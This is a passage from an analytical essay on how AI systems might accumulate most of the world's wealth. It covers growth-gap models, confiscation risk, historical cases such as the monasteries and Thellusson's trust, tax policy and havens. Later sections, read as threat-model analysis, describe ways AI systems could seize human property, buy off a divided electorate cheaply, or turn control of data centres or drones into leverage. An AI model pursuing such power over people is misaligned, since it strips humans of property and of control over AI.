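Suppose that each year humans confiscate all AI-controlled wealth with probability h. The chance that this wealth stays under AI control for T years is then (1 − h)^T. If h is 1%, there is about a 40% chance that it lasts 92 years (0.99^92) and about a 1% chance that it lasts 460.

| Growth gap, points a year | Years from 1% to 50% | Chance of lasting that long at 0.1% a year | At 1% a year | At 5% a year |
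|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 460 | 63% | 1% | almost nil |
| 2 | 230 | 79% | 10% | almost nil |
| 5 | 92 | 91% | 40% | 1% |
| 20 | 23 | 98% | 79% | 31% |

The chance of reaching half is roughly 99^(−h/g), where g is the growth gap and h is the yearly risk of losing the holding, so halving the gap lowers the chance as much as doubling the risk. When the gap is small, even a low yearly risk makes reaching half unlikely. With the half-point gap that came from the cost of supervision, reaching half takes 919 years, and a holding with a 1% yearly risk has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of lasting that long.

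AI systems might start again after a confiscation. If they always restarted immediately with 1% of all wealth, they would take about 150 years on average to get through 92 years in a row without a confiscation, but about 10,000 years to get through 460 in a row.

They might also spread their wealth across many countries, so that no government could take all of it. Suppose governments confiscate a steady fraction h of AI wealth each year and give it to humans. The share equation becomes

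ds/dt = s × (g × (1 − s) − h)

and the AI share s levels off at 1 − h/g, or falls to zero if h is at least as large as g. With confiscation at 1% a year, a five-point gap takes AI systems to 80% of all wealth, a two-point gap to 50%, and a one-point gap to nothing. Spreading the wealth removes the risk of sudden ruin, but it also puts a ceiling on the share.

The 1% figure is only an illustration, and the real risk would probably change as the AI share grew. Governments have more reason to confiscate a large fortune than a small one. Mowshowitz expects that if voters kept real control while inequality became extreme, they would tax or confiscate the largest concentrations of wealth. But the risk might fall again for an owner rich enough to influence the government.

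### Accumulation that states stopped

Medieval monasteries are probably the closest historical parallel to an AI owner. A monastery did not die or divide its land among heirs, and it kept receiving gifts from people who did. When land in England passed to the Church, lords also lost some of the payments they had collected whenever a tenant died. Edward I banned such transfers in 1279 with the Statute of Mortmain ("dead hand"). The Crown then sold exemptions, so the ban slowed the Church's accumulation of land without ending it.

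Henry VIII ended it between 1536 and 1540, when he closed roughly 800 religious houses and took their property. He had broken with Rome and needed money, and the monasteries had a lot of land and little means of defending it. Humans could seize AI systems' property in the same way for as long as they controlled the police and the army. But more than 250 years passed between Edward's statute and Henry's seizures, and with a five-point growth gap AI systems would need only 184 years to go from 1% of all wealth to 99%.

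Parliament reacted much faster to Peter Thellusson, a London merchant banker who died in 1797. The Scottish Law Commission describes the case in a discussion paper on how long trusts should be allowed to bind property. After providing for his family, Thellusson left about £600,000 in trust, more than the £500,000 that the government borrowed from the Bank of England in 1790. The trustees were to reinvest all the income in land until his three sons had died, along with every grandson and grandson's child who was alive or in the womb at his death. Nobody alive when he died could receive the accumulated fund. According to the report of the first court case, the fund would grow to more than £19 million after 70 years at 5% interest.

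His family sued and lost. Lord Loughborough, the Lord Chancellor, disliked the will but ruled in April 1799 that he had no power as a judge to make new law. He then took a bill to Parliament, which passed it by 50 votes to 3, and the Accumulations Act became law in July 1800. It let a trust accumulate income only for the lifetime of the person who set it up, for 21 years after their death, or while certain heirs were children. One supporter of the bill warned of "danger and injury" to the state. The official notes to the *Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009* likewise mention a fear that private wealth might threaten the power of the Crown.

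Parliament passed the law because of a forecast, long before the fortune had grown, and did not apply it to Thellusson's own trust. Under a similar law, AI systems that already held wealth might therefore keep it, but later ones could not accumulate wealth in the same way.

A 21-year limit would stop most of the compounding if it applied to AI owners, because a five-point gap raises a 1% share only to 2.8% in that time. But the Act restricted only trusts, so living owners could still save without limit. It also allowed a trust to accumulate for its founder's whole life, which might never end if a court accepted an AI system as the founder.

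Many places have since dropped such limits. Manitoba abolished its restrictions in 1983, Jersey and Guernsey did so in 2006 and 2007, and several American states have followed, chiefly for tax reasons. England's 2009 Act abolished the rule on accumulation, but a separate rule limits most trusts to 125 years. The Scottish Law Commission considers the old worry about huge landed estates out of date. It wants courts to be able to alter a private trust after 25 years if circumstances have changed. This would also let human beneficiaries ask a court to change a trust that reinvested everything.

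Courts could sometimes stop accumulation without a new statute. In the 1740s a Scottish landowner, John M'Culloch, tied up the rents of his estates for 60 years after he and his wife had both died. His family complained that the heir was starving for the benefit of great-grandchildren, and in 1752 the judges unanimously struck the arrangement down.

### Fortunes that nobody seized

Thellusson's trust never became dangerous. The last of the nine people whose lives it depended on died in 1856. Three years later the estate was worth little more than £500,000, though it would have passed £10 million if it had grown at 5% a year.

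The cost of the family's lawsuits cannot fully explain the estate's slow growth, although the Scottish Law Commission quotes historians who blame the lawsuits and the lawyers. The litigation lasted about 60 years, produced more than 950 court orders and cost an estimated £150,000. That is £2,500 a year, about an eighth of the estate's original income of nearly £20,000. If the trustees had reinvested the rest at the same yield, the estate would still have grown to more than £3 million. The Court of Chancery had taken over the administration, and in 1831 Lord Chancellor Brougham joked that it had made the accumulation harmless, noting that the estate's income had risen only to about £22,000 in 33 years.

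AI owners would probably administer their own assets better than Chancery administered Thellusson's estate. Humans would be at greater risk of poor administration if AI systems came to run the courts, banks and land registries. Suppose human wealth grew at about 0.3% a year, as Thellusson's income did up to 1831, while AI wealth grew at 5%. The AI share of total wealth would rise from 1% to half in about a century, even if no human's property title were cancelled.

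Benjamin Franklin's two bequests show how well property rights can hold. Franklin, who died in 1790, left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia, to lend at 5% to young married tradesmen. He expected each fund to reach £131,000 after a century. Each city would then spend £100,000 on public works and lend out the rest for another hundred years, growing it to £4,061,000.

Boston soon ran short of suitable borrowers as apprenticeships declined and sureties became hard to find, according to the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts in *The Franklin Foundation vs. Attorney General & others* (1960). By 1836 less than 6% of the fund was on loan to tradesmen, and the loans stopped in 1886. The managers put most of the money into an insurance company instead. Philadelphia kept lending to individuals. The Christian Science Monitor's *Benjamin Franklin bankrolled 200 years of small business loans*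 lists defaults, incompetence and graft among the causes of both cities' difficulties.

Boston's fund ended with $4,646,613, according to the same court's *Franklin Foundation v. Attorney General* (1993), and Philadelphia's with $2,256,952, according to a newspaper column by DeLeon (1993). Carosa (2017) calculates that Boston fell nearly 33% short of Franklin's target and Philadelphia almost 70%. These percentages are consistent with converting the target from pounds at the exchange rate of about 1990. At the rate in Franklin's day, $4,444 per £1,000, Boston reached only about a quarter of the target and Philadelphia an eighth.

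| | Growth in the first period | Growth in the second period |
|---|---|---|
| Franklin's plan | 5% a year | 5% a year |
| Boston (periods divide in 1891) | 4.6% | 4.0% |
| Philadelphia (periods divide in 1907) | about 3% | about 5% |

The Philadelphia rates are based on Philanthropy Roundtable's *What “Miracle of Compound Interest”?*, which reports that the fund held $172,350 in 1907 and gave $133,076 of it to a science museum. In Boston, growing at 4% instead of 5% in the second century cut the final sum by a factor of 2.6, and the payout Franklin had ordered cut it by a factor of 4.2. An AI owner that spent nothing would avoid the payout and might avoid the graft, but it could lose its original line of business, as Boston's fund did.

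Politicians tried to get the Boston money early. In 1958 the Massachusetts legislature voted to give it to a technical college, subject to the court's approval, and the court refused. In 1977 a bill proposed to promise it to Boston University, and the judges advised that this would be unconstitutional. If the yearly chance of confiscation had been 1%, the chance of two independent funds both surviving 200 years would have been less than 2%. Both of Franklin's did, which suggests a lower risk for funds of this kind, although people remember them partly because they survived. But the funds were too small to threaten anyone, and governments had a reason to wait because the money would eventually go to the cities and states. Governments would have less reason to wait for AI systems that never intended to pay out.

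Large family fortunes also tend to fall behind without anyone confiscating them. In *The Myth of Dynastic Wealth*, Arnott, Bernstein and Wu dispute Piketty's view that large fortunes outgrow the economy. According to the Washington Examiner's *Piketty's erroneous data*, they found that only 69 of the 400 people on the 1982 *Forbes* list of the richest Americans were still on it in 2014, even counting descendants, a loss of more than 5% a year. The wealth of those who remained had grown far more slowly than if they had held stocks and bonds.

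A family can drop off the list while getting richer if others get richer faster. Zheng (2021) found that newly rich households accounted for about half of the rise in top wealth shares over short periods between 1982 and 2018, and for more than 80% over longer ones. Some families did lose most of their money. The Japanese businessman Yoshiaki Tsutsumi was the richest person in the world in 1987, with $20 billion, but was worth $1.2 billion in 2006. In between, the Tokyo exchange delisted his railway company over insider trading and false shareholder records, according to an article from the Cato Institute.

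AI systems could avoid some of the things that erode family fortunes, such as division among heirs, but they would still be exposed to bad investments and scandals. Turnover among the richest protects humans only if the newcomers are human, because a fortune that passes from one AI system to another leaves the total AI share of wealth unchanged.

### Whether AI systems would honour human claims

Assadi expects AI systems with property to defend the legal order that protects them from one another. If so, robbing humans would set a precedent that is dangerous to the AI systems themselves. One reason societies do not confiscate the savings of everyone over 80, who could hardly resist, is that younger people would wonder whether they were next. Each generation of AI systems might have the same worry about its more capable successors.

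*Dos Capital* collects several replies. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, compares human property claims against superintelligent AI to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card and waving it at the sea. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, points out that property rights have historically not held up well through changes of this size. The technology analyst Ben Thompson finds it odd to suppose that AI could acquire such abilities and still obey property law as people understood it in 2025.

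These three doubt that human property law would survive at all. Mowshowitz's objection is harder for Assadi to answer because it applies even if AI systems want secure property. He argues that if humans were not losing their wealth fast enough, AI systems could coordinate to take it while still respecting each other's property. He writes that this has commonly happened to groups with a large share of wealth but little power, though he does not name any.

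The monasteries fit his description well. The Crown sold much of their land to nobles and gentry, and when Mary I restored Catholicism in the 1550s, Parliament confirmed the buyers' titles. The owners who lost everything belonged to an easily defined category, so the seizure did not make other landowners' property worthless.

Seizing property can also badly damage the economy of the country that does it. Uganda's economy shrank after Idi Amin expelled the country's Asian minority in 1972 and gave their businesses to his supporters. But much of the damage came from losing the people who knew how to run the businesses, and AI systems that seized property would avoid that damage if they no longer needed human skills.

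The two sides disagree mainly about how much security AI systems would lose by robbing humans. Suppose AI systems own 90 of 100 units of wealth and take the other ten, increasing their wealth by 11%. If the precedent then costs them an extra 1% of their wealth each year, through theft from one another or protection against it, the gain is gone in about 11 years, so patient AI systems would leave humans alone. If humans owned half of all wealth, taking it would double the AI systems' wealth, and the same yearly cost would take 69 years to cancel the gain. If the precedent cost nothing, even the last ten units would be worth taking, unless humans could make the seizure itself cost more than that.

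Human property would therefore be in most danger while humans were still rich but could no longer defend themselves. The risk would be lower if humans and AI systems owned shares in the same companies through the same funds, because it would be harder to cancel the humans' claims without casting doubt on the AI systems' claims. It would also be lower if AI systems had conflicting aims, because they would have to agree on how to divide what they took, and they could lose more in a fight over it than the human share was worth.

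## Taxes, transfers and spending rules

Governments do not have to seize AI-controlled wealth to stop it from becoming nearly all wealth. They could take a small part of it every year and give that part to humans. Let τ be the fraction of AI wealth, A, that passes to humans in a year, and let H be human wealth. Then

dA/dt = (g_A − τ)A and dH/dt = g_H H + τA

The transfer leaves total wealth unchanged, so it simply subtracts τs from the speed at which the AI share s rises:

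ds/dt = s[g(1 − s) − τ]

Here g is the growth gap before the transfer. The equation is the same as the earlier one for steady confiscation, with τ in place of h, so the AI share again settles where the bracket equals zero, at s = 1 − τ/g.

If AI wealth would otherwise grow five percentage points a year faster than human wealth, and a transfer moves 2% of AI wealth to humans each year, the AI share settles at 60%. At that share, AI systems own 60 of every 100 units of wealth and hand over 1.2 units a year, which adds 3% to the 40 units that humans own. The transfer slows AI growth by two points and speeds up human growth by three, which together cancel the five-point gap. With the same gap, a transfer of 5% or more drives the AI share towards zero.

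| Growth gap before the transfer | Final AI share with a 1% transfer | With a 2% transfer | With a 5% transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 points | 80% | 60% | 0% |
| 20 points | 95% | 90% | 75% |

The table assumes that the growth gap stays fixed, that AI owners pay in full and that no capital moves to places with lower taxes. If faster economic growth widened the gap from five percentage points to twenty, a 2% transfer would hold the AI share at 90% instead of 60%. A tax on capital income would adjust better because it collects more when returns rise.

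The transfer must also continue every year. If the growth gap were five percentage points a year, a single 5% levy on a small AI holding would set it back by about one year, and the AI share would still approach 100% in the long run.

A transfer slows the whole economy if AI owners save more than the people who receive the money. Suppose human wealth grows by 3% a year and AI wealth by 8%. Without a transfer, overall growth would climb towards 8% as AI systems came to own everything. If 2% of AI wealth were transferred to people each year, overall growth would settle at 6%, but human wealth would also grow at 6%. People would own a larger share of a smaller economy, and would eventually be far richer than with 3% growth.

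### Spending the proceeds or saving them

The equation adds the transfer to human wealth, which is correct only if people save it. If they spend it all on machine-made goods, a 2% transfer cuts the growth gap from five points to three. The AI share still approaches 100%, but takes 153 years instead of 92 to rise from 1% to 50%. If people save half of what they receive, the AI share settles at 75%.

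A basic income and a yearly grant of shares can therefore cost the payer the same but have opposite effects on who ends up with the wealth. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) work out the best tax for people who spend everything they receive. In their model, an AI entity owns all the capital and uses a fixed fraction of output for its own purposes. The government takes a fraction τ of what remains for people to consume, and the AI entity reinvests the rest.

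They compare this with harvesting a tree. A higher τ gives people more now, but it leaves less capital to tax next year and every year after that. If a doubling of consumption is always worth the same amount, and people multiply the value of each further year by β, the best τ maximises

ln(τ)/(1 − β) + β × ln(1 − τ)/(1 − β)²

The first term is the gain from taking a larger slice each year, and the second is the loss from slower growth. The best rate is τ = 1 − β, or about 4% a year if β is 0.96. Neither the productivity of capital nor the AI's own patience affects this rate. If γ is 2 instead of 1, each further doubling of consumption is worth less, so people have more reason to take the money early. The best rate is then about 11% when capital has a net productivity of 20%.

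People in this model may live very well, but they own nothing at any tax rate. If they saved the proceeds of the same 4% tax instead of spending them, and the growth gap were five percentage points, they would end up with 80% of all wealth. The best tax for human consumption is therefore a poor guide to which tax would best preserve their share of wealth.

### The instruments compared

Trammell and Patel discuss six ways to limit inequality among human owners. Some of these methods work much less well against non-human owners.

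| Instrument | Effect on the AI share of wealth | Cost in growth |
|---|---|---|
| Progressive tax on capital, with the proceeds going to humans who save them | Lowers the final share | High, because it discourages saving |
| Inheritance tax | None, if AI owners do not die | Lower than for a capital tax |
| Flat consumption tax, paid out equally | The thriftiest owners can still end up with everything | None in the simplest model |
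| Tax on natural resources | Lowers the final share a little | None |
| Minimum spending rule | Delays the rise, or stops it if the rule closes the gap | High, and it encourages waste |
| Wider access to private investments | Delays the rise, or stops it if returns become equal | None, though it may put public money at risk |

Trammell and Patel's main proposal is a high and progressive tax on capital. They accept that it would be more inefficient than a capital tax is now. Today growth comes mainly from labour-saving technology, so a lower saving rate has little effect on long-run growth. In an economy that grows by building more machines, saving less permanently slows growth.

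Progressive rates would be hard to apply to AI owners. If a tax began at $1 billion, an AI system with $100 billion could escape it by splitting the money equally among 200 copies of itself. A flat tax on all capital, with the revenue shared equally among all humans, would avoid this problem. Nobody would have to work out which assets AI systems controlled, because humans as a group would get back what they paid plus everything AI owners paid. An AI system that used a person as a front could collect only that person's share.

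The growth gap also depends on whether the government taxes wealth or the income from it. Suppose AI systems earn 12% on their wealth, humans earn 7%, and both reinvest everything. Before any payouts, a 2% tax on everyone's wealth leaves the gap at five percentage points, while a 50% tax on everyone's capital income cuts it to 2.5. The income tax narrows the gap because it takes a larger share of wealth from whoever earns the higher return.

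Trammell and Patel favour taxing large inheritances. This would discourage saving relatively little, because people care less about bequests than about their own spending. Mowshowitz objects that neither AI systems nor the very rich would die in the world Trammell and Patel describe. An inheritance tax that reached only people who die would move money from some humans to others. If the recipients spent more of it than the heirs would have, the growth gap would widen.

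A government could treat an AI owner as if it died every 30 years and tax 40% of its wealth each time. This would equal a capital tax of about 1.7% a year, and would hold the AI share at roughly two thirds if the growth gap were five points.

Taxes on land and minerals avoid the two main drawbacks of a capital tax, because owners cannot make less land or move it abroad. But the tax cannot exceed the rent, or nobody would want to own the land, so it can raise at most the roughly 5% of total income that natural resources now earn. If wealth earns 10% a year, resource rents equal 0.5% of wealth, and taxing them completely would hold the AI share of wealth at 90% with a growth gap of five percentage points. The tax would matter most to people who had sold their land, because it would return some of the rent they had given up.

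Korinek and Lockwood would add other things that nobody can reproduce, such as radio spectrum, satellite orbits and some unique datasets, as well as monopoly profits. In principle a government could take nearly all such income without discouraging investment, but it would have to distinguish monopoly profits from the rewards of risky investments that happened to succeed.

Minimum spending rules would extend to individuals the 5% spending rule for American foundations. If an AI owner's wealth grew faster than humans' only because it spent two percentage points less of its wealth, requiring it to spend two points more would keep each side's share constant. But spending is hard to define. An AI system that bought computing power to run more copies of itself could call the purchase consumption, and Trammell and Patel expect some human owners to choose spending that resembles investment, such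 as research. Mowshowitz expects enormous waste from owners who must spend and have nothing to buy.

Another option is a maximum spending rate for humans, but not for AI systems, meant to stop people from using up assets that they and their heirs would need forever. It would narrow the gap by raising human saving, and it would speed up growth, but people would have to accept a limit on how much of their own money they could spend.

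Wider access to private investments would raise the returns of small savers. Governments could let banks put deposits into riskier assets, backed by stronger deposit insurance, or make it cheaper for fast-growing firms to list on a stock exchange. If three points of a five-point gap came from investments closed to the public, opening them would narrow it to two points. An AI share of 1% would then take 230 years to reach half, instead of 92.

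Korinek and Lockwood put more weight on spreading ownership before the transition, through sovereign wealth funds or by giving everyone shares in AI companies. A public fund that earned the same rate of return as AI owners and reinvested everything would cap the AI share, as the private trusts described earlier would. This would require no tax on AI systems, but citizens would have to go generations without withdrawing money from the fund.

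### Taxing consumption instead of capital

Objecting to Trammell and Patel, the economist Tom Holden argued that only inequality in consumption matters. He would tax consumption, because if production needs only capital, taking capital from its owners reduces investment.

In an economy without labour, a flat consumption tax has the unusual advantage of not discouraging saving. It takes the same fraction of spending whenever the spending happens, so nobody gains by spending now instead of later. For the same reason, it doesn't stop thrifty owners from gaining a larger share of wealth.

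Suppose two owners start with equal wealth and both earn 10%. One spends 1% of her wealth a year and the other 5%. After a century, the thrifty owner has 98% of their combined wealth and consumes 11 times as much as the other. If the government instead taxes away half of all spending and splits the revenue equally between them, and they spend those payments too, the thrifty owner consumes only 2.4 times as much but still has 98% of the wealth. Trammell and Patel accept that such a tax allows complete concentration of capital in the limit.

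They reply to Holden that consumption taxes would equalise income after tax but leave ownership, and the power that may come with it, concentrated among a few people. A tax that took more from bigger spenders would also slow growth about as much as a tax on capital income, since owners eventually spend what they invest. If the rich doubted the tax would last, they could put off spending until a government lowered it.

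The case for a consumption tax is weaker still when the owner is an AI system. Mowshowitz points out that AI systems do not consume in the ordinary sense, so the tax would fall on humans and speed up their loss of influence. Korinek and Lockwood's answer depends on the stage. In their first stage, machines have replaced most labour but humans are still the consumers, and a consumption tax is the best instrument. In the second, AI systems use a growing share of output for purposes that a consumption tax does not reach, so governments have to tax AI capital directly.

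A permanent 50% tax on spending would, in principle, entitle the public to half of whatever an AI system ever spends on its own ends. But a system that saved for 300 years would pay nothing during that time. By the end it might own nearly everything, and a government would then have to collect an enormous bill from it.

### Who bears a tax on capital

Albrecht argues that workers would pay for a capital tax during the transition, while wages still exist. Savers who don't get the after-tax return they require spend their money instead of investing it. Capital then falls until the pre-tax return has risen enough to make up for the tax. Workers have fewer machines to work with, so they earn less.

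His point can be tested on the earlier economy of 100 workers, in which machines and workers are gross substitutes. With his hurdle of 33% and no tax, owners stop at about 980 machines, and total wages are 103. A 50% tax on capital income, net of the cost of replacing worn-out machines, raises the return that machines must earn before tax from 3% to 6%. Owners then keep only 517 machines, and wages fall to 82. The tax raises 15.5, so workers are worse off by almost 6 even if they receive all of it.

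Albrecht concludes that the same conditions that let capital accumulate explosively also make taxing it useless to workers. A worldwide tax would stop capital from moving abroad, but it could not make anyone save. He mentions economist Basil Halperin's point that governments could still tax consumption or land.

The result depends on savers insisting on a fixed return. The AI entity in Korinek and Lockwood's model reinvests the same fraction of its resources whatever the tax rate, so a tax slows its accumulation only by reducing those resources. If AI owners did respond as Albrecht expects, they would avoid the tax by spending their capital, which would still reduce their share of wealth. His objection is therefore strong against a tax meant to raise workers' incomes but much weaker against one meant to limit AI ownership.

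After full automation there are hardly any wages left to fall, so the objection becomes that the tax slows growth. Mowshowitz thinks slower growth is easy to accept if the aim is only to keep everyone comfortable, because a very small tax on an enormous economy would be enough.

Other models of the transition favour taxing capital. In *Optimal taxes and basic income during an episode of automation*, Atolia, Holland and Kreamer ask what workers would choose if they could vote for a partial basic income. In the long run, the workers would fund it by taxing capital at a higher rate than labour. Philip Bond and Lukas Kremens compare redistribution with slowing automation, and find that taxing capital income and redistributing the revenue is the better policy.

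The share equation gives one reason why slowing automation might not limit AI's share of wealth. If slower automation reduced the growth of human and AI wealth equally, the gap between their growth rates would stay the same and only the economy would be smaller. Slowing automation would help if it narrowed that gap, or if it gave people time to buy assets or set up a tax before AI systems had much wealth.

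### Taxes that people have proposed

Recent proposals target human owners, companies or the use of AI, not AI systems that accumulate wealth for themselves. The Asset's *Taxing AI to serve public good* argues for a tax on AI because present tax systems tax labour more heavily than capital, which encourages firms to replace workers. The tax would also protect the revenue of governments that rely on income and payroll taxes if many people lost their jobs.

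Kritik Bakis' *We will need a new tax code for the wealth AI creates* proposes ending most of the special treatment of capital gains in the United States, with exceptions for homes and family farms. It estimates this could raise about $400 billion a year. The money would go first to people whose work AI has affected, and then to refunding federal income tax for Americans who earn less than $75,000. If the recipients spent most of this money, the tax would do little to spread ownership.

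Other proposals would tax computing hardware, robots, or the tokens (small units of text) that language models produce. Korinek and Lockwood sort them by what they effectively tax. A charge on tokens that consumers buy is a consumption tax, which governments could add to an existing value-added tax. It would fall on the people who use AI and leave an AI system's savings untaxed. A tax on computing hardware is a capital tax. Korinek and Lockwood think it would mostly discourage useful investment while humans own the hardware, but could become important once AI systems hold it for their own purposes.

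Existing taxes on company profits might be adapted to limit AI's accumulation of wealth, because they already apply to owners that are not people. However, companies can deduct the cost of their equipment and the interest on their debts, which leaves the ordinary return on an investment roughly untaxed. For some equipment bought with borrowed money, the deductions turn the tax into a subsidy. To limit accumulation, the tax would have to exclude these deductions.

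The proposed 2026 Billionaires Tax Act in California is a more direct attempt to tax wealth. It would cover unrealised gains, including hard-to-sell stakes in young companies, at values set by the state. Early in 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom opposed it, and traders on a prediction market put its chance of raising more than $1 billion at 19%. Mowshowitz thought even that was too high, and argued that the tax would drive technology firms out of San Francisco. In his reading of past cases, many rich people put up with high taxes on income and realised gains, but wealth taxes make them leave with their capital.

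### Mobile capital and tax havens

Investors can move capital between countries more easily than workers can relocate. Trammell and Patel think this is probably why most countries already tax capital income less than wages, and they expect automation to make the problem worse.

An owner can move most equipment to another country without shipping it, by letting it wear out in one place and building its replacement in the other. Suppose she has equal amounts of capital in two countries and one raises its tax, so she puts all her new investment in the other. If capital earns 5%, the low-tax country will have twice as much of her capital as the high-tax country after around a decade. If capital earns 100%, this takes no more than a year. Rapid obsolescence makes the shift faster still, because the capital she left behind loses value sooner. If machines lost 30% of their value a year, that capital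 would halve in about two years.

Today capital needs skilled workers, who live in particular places. A fully automated factory could operate almost anywhere, including at sea or in space, where no country has the right to tax it.

A single tax haven could undo the limit in the transfer equation. Suppose AI systems own 10% of all wealth and keep a tenth of it in a haven, while every other country taxes away the rest. The remaining AI wealth is 1% of all wealth and still grows five percentage points a year faster than human wealth, so it reaches half in 92 years. Without any tax, the original 10% would have reached half in 44 years, so taxing away nine tenths of AI wealth would delay that point by only 48 years.

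Large countries can now discipline tax havens with little harm to themselves. In 2010 the United States threatened foreign banks with a 30% tax on payments from America unless they reported their American customers, and Switzerland gave up its banking secrecy. Such threats work because a haven's small population keeps its economy small.

In a fully automated economy, population would no longer set that limit. Trammell and Patel worry that the country that attracted the most capital might soon outgrow all the others combined, citing Tom Davidson's 2025 Forethought essay on national output, described earlier. A haven that began with 1% of world output and grew 30 percentage points a year faster than everyone else would match the rest of the world's output in about 15 years. By then it might be able to threaten the countries that had planned to sanction it. An agreement would have to be in force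 before the haven became large, but each country would have a reason to stay out of it to become the haven itself.

Mowshowitz is less worried about enforcement on Earth. Governments have used capital controls before, and he thinks the major powers could impose a wealth tax on weaker jurisdictions. This would require the major powers to agree with one another, and Trammell and Patel doubt that they would. They have what they call a tenuous hope that AI itself might help, by detecting cheating sooner and making it possible to promise a punishment that nobody could later call off. Mowshowitz doubts that a tax would work over interstellar distances, because a government could not easily collect from the owner of another galaxy.

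## From a share of wealth to a share of power

AI systems could own nearly everything and still be unable to decide what happens. Power is the ability to decide outcomes that others would decide differently. An owner who closes a country's only port while everyone else wants it open has a great deal of power over other people, but one who spends a billion dollars on a private telescope has none if nobody minds the purchase.

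A shareholder's power in a company vote can be very different from her share of the company's wealth. Suppose three shareholders hold 49%, 49% and 2%, and a simple majority decides. Any two can outvote the third, so the smallest holder has as much power as either of the others. If one of the large holders then buys two percentage points from the other, she has 51% and can decide every vote alone, while the holders with 47% and 2% both have no power over the outcome.

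### A rich minority under a state it doesn't control

Wealth does not always protect its owner from the state. Mikhail Khodorkovsky was the richest person in Russia when the police arrested him in 2003. He spent ten years in prison, and the state sold off the main part of his oil company. Henry VIII similarly seized the property of England's monasteries. AIs that owned wealth might be weaker still, because they would have no votes and perhaps no legal title to what they controlled.

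Wealth can also change what the state does. Mowshowitz quotes the investor Paul Graham, who lists three ways the rich turn money into political power: they tilt elections, pay bribes for pardons and buy news media. Graham writes that he can no longer say technology billionaires do none of this, though he thinks it is still rare among them.

An owner would not need a large share of the world's wealth to try to gain political influence. A fortune of $1 trillion, roughly 0.2% of all private wealth, would yield $50 billion a year at a 5% return. That is about three times the total spending on the 2024 American federal elections. Spending on this scale wouldn't guarantee influence, and it would probably draw attention. AI systems could gain political influence long before they owned half of the world's wealth, or still lack it when they owned nearly all of it.

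### Half of all wealth against a divided majority

Suppose AI systems own 110 units of wealth and 11 humans own 10 units each. The humans vote on whether to confiscate the AI wealth and divide it equally, which would double each human's wealth. If they acted together, they would win.

Political economists have shown that an owner can defeat such a vote for very little. The AI systems promise 11 units to anyone who casts the deciding vote against confiscation, and 0.1 to anyone else who votes against it. A voter who expects to decide the outcome prefers the 11 units to the 10 she would gain from confiscation. If she doesn't expect to decide it, she may as well take the 0.1. All 11 therefore vote against, which means that no single vote is decisive and the AI systems owe each voter only 0.1. They pay 1.1 units in total and keep 110.

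The trick requires the voters to believe the promise and the owner to see how they voted. A secret ballot or a binding agreement among the voters would prevent it. The owner has power in this example because the majority cannot act together.

An owner that votes as a bloc may need much less than half of the votes to control a company. Suppose a company has 10,000 votes, an AI system holds 100 of them, and the other shareholders vote as if by coin toss. Their votes nearly cancel out, so the AI system's 1% decides about 68% of the ballots. But if each of the others has even a 52% chance of opposing it, the AI system gets its way less than once in 500 ballots. A small amount of agreement among humans would therefore greatly reduce the AI system's influence.

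Christiano suggests that people who can't agree how to govern their resources together could concentrate them by lottery. If 99 groups with 1% each pooled their influence and drew a winner, one group would control all 99%. Each group's expected influence would stay at 1%, but 98 of them would end up with none. He also mentions less drastic arrangements, such as joint ventures in which members can vote to overrule certain uses of what they produce.

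### A small share that includes the army or the computers

The world spends roughly 2.5% of its output on its armed forces, yet whoever commands them can take much of the rest. Control of computing infrastructure could also bring power far beyond its share of wealth. Suppose data centres make up 2% of all wealth, and that without them yearly output would fall from 100 units to 20. Many owners competing to rent them out would each earn an ordinary return, but a single owner able to switch them all off could bargain over the 80 units a year that depend on them. An even split would give the owner 40% of world output.

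Her leverage depends on how the others can respond to her threat. If they could build replacements in two years, the threat could deprive them of at most 160 units in total. If a government could send soldiers to take over the buildings undamaged, the threat would give her very little leverage. If she also controlled the soldiers' weapons, she would hardly need to bargain.

Statistics on wealth could miss this kind of power completely. An AI system that operated a state's drones would have no share of wealth until it stopped taking orders. It would then gain wealth through its power rather than through the growth gap.

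### Getting richer while losing influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* describes a slower change in which nobody seizes power. Kulveit and colleagues start from the fact that the economy now runs mostly on human choices. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of American output, and around 60% of output has traditionally gone to workers. Companies need workers to make things that people will buy. Consumers can boycott a company, and workers can strike or refuse to join it.

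Strikes have little force if AI systems can do the work, and boycotts have little if humans are minor customers. Suppose the economy produces 100 units a year and humans decide how to spend 95 of them. Later it produces 2,000 units and humans decide how to spend 400. They can buy over four times as much as before, but the share of production they direct has fallen from 95% to 20%. Kulveit and colleagues write that by the end of such a transition, almost all economic activity might consist of building computing infrastructure and running calculations that no human understands or needs, even if people still lived as well as they do now.

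This would not show up in growth figures, since output and human incomes would both be rising. Kulveit and colleagues therefore propose other measures, such as the AI share of output, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the amount AI systems spend unsupervised. They argue from incentives and do not estimate how quickly this would happen.

People with rising incomes might still become less able to afford things in fixed supply, such as land. If land prices rose by 5% a year along with total wealth, and human incomes rose by 3%, the amount of land a person could afford would halve in about 36 years.

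They expect something similar in culture. Many Indigenous artists in North America now have better tools and wider audiences than ever, while their cultures have become marginal in the countries around them. Human culture could likewise flourish even as AI systems produced most books, films and conversations, and human artists increasingly worked to please AI audiences. People would then have less influence over which ideas spread. Harmful ideologies have so far needed living humans to carry them, which has limited the damage they could do, but an ideology that AI systems carried would not have that limit.

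Elections might continue while politicians relied on AI systems for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law meant. A committee that wanted to check the advice might need another AI system to explain it.

### How the losses reinforce one another

Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that people could adequately protect one kind of influence by using another, for instance by voting for laws that preserve human incomes.

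The tobacco industry used its money for decades to shape public policy and public attitudes, at the expense of its customers' health. Many governments did eventually tax and restrict tobacco, which offers some comfort, but they had voters who were dying of it and public health systems that paid for the treatment.

Measures that protect citizens can also make them vulnerable in another way. If the state taxes AI companies and supports everybody from the proceeds, citizens keep their incomes, but the state no longer depends on taxing their work. They then have more to fear from the state because it has less reason to listen to them.

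AI systems can gain power without plotting against anyone. A company that replaces its staff with AI, a government that automates its defence to keep up with a rival, and a lonely person who prefers an AI companion all act for ordinary reasons, but each makes the world depend slightly less on humans.

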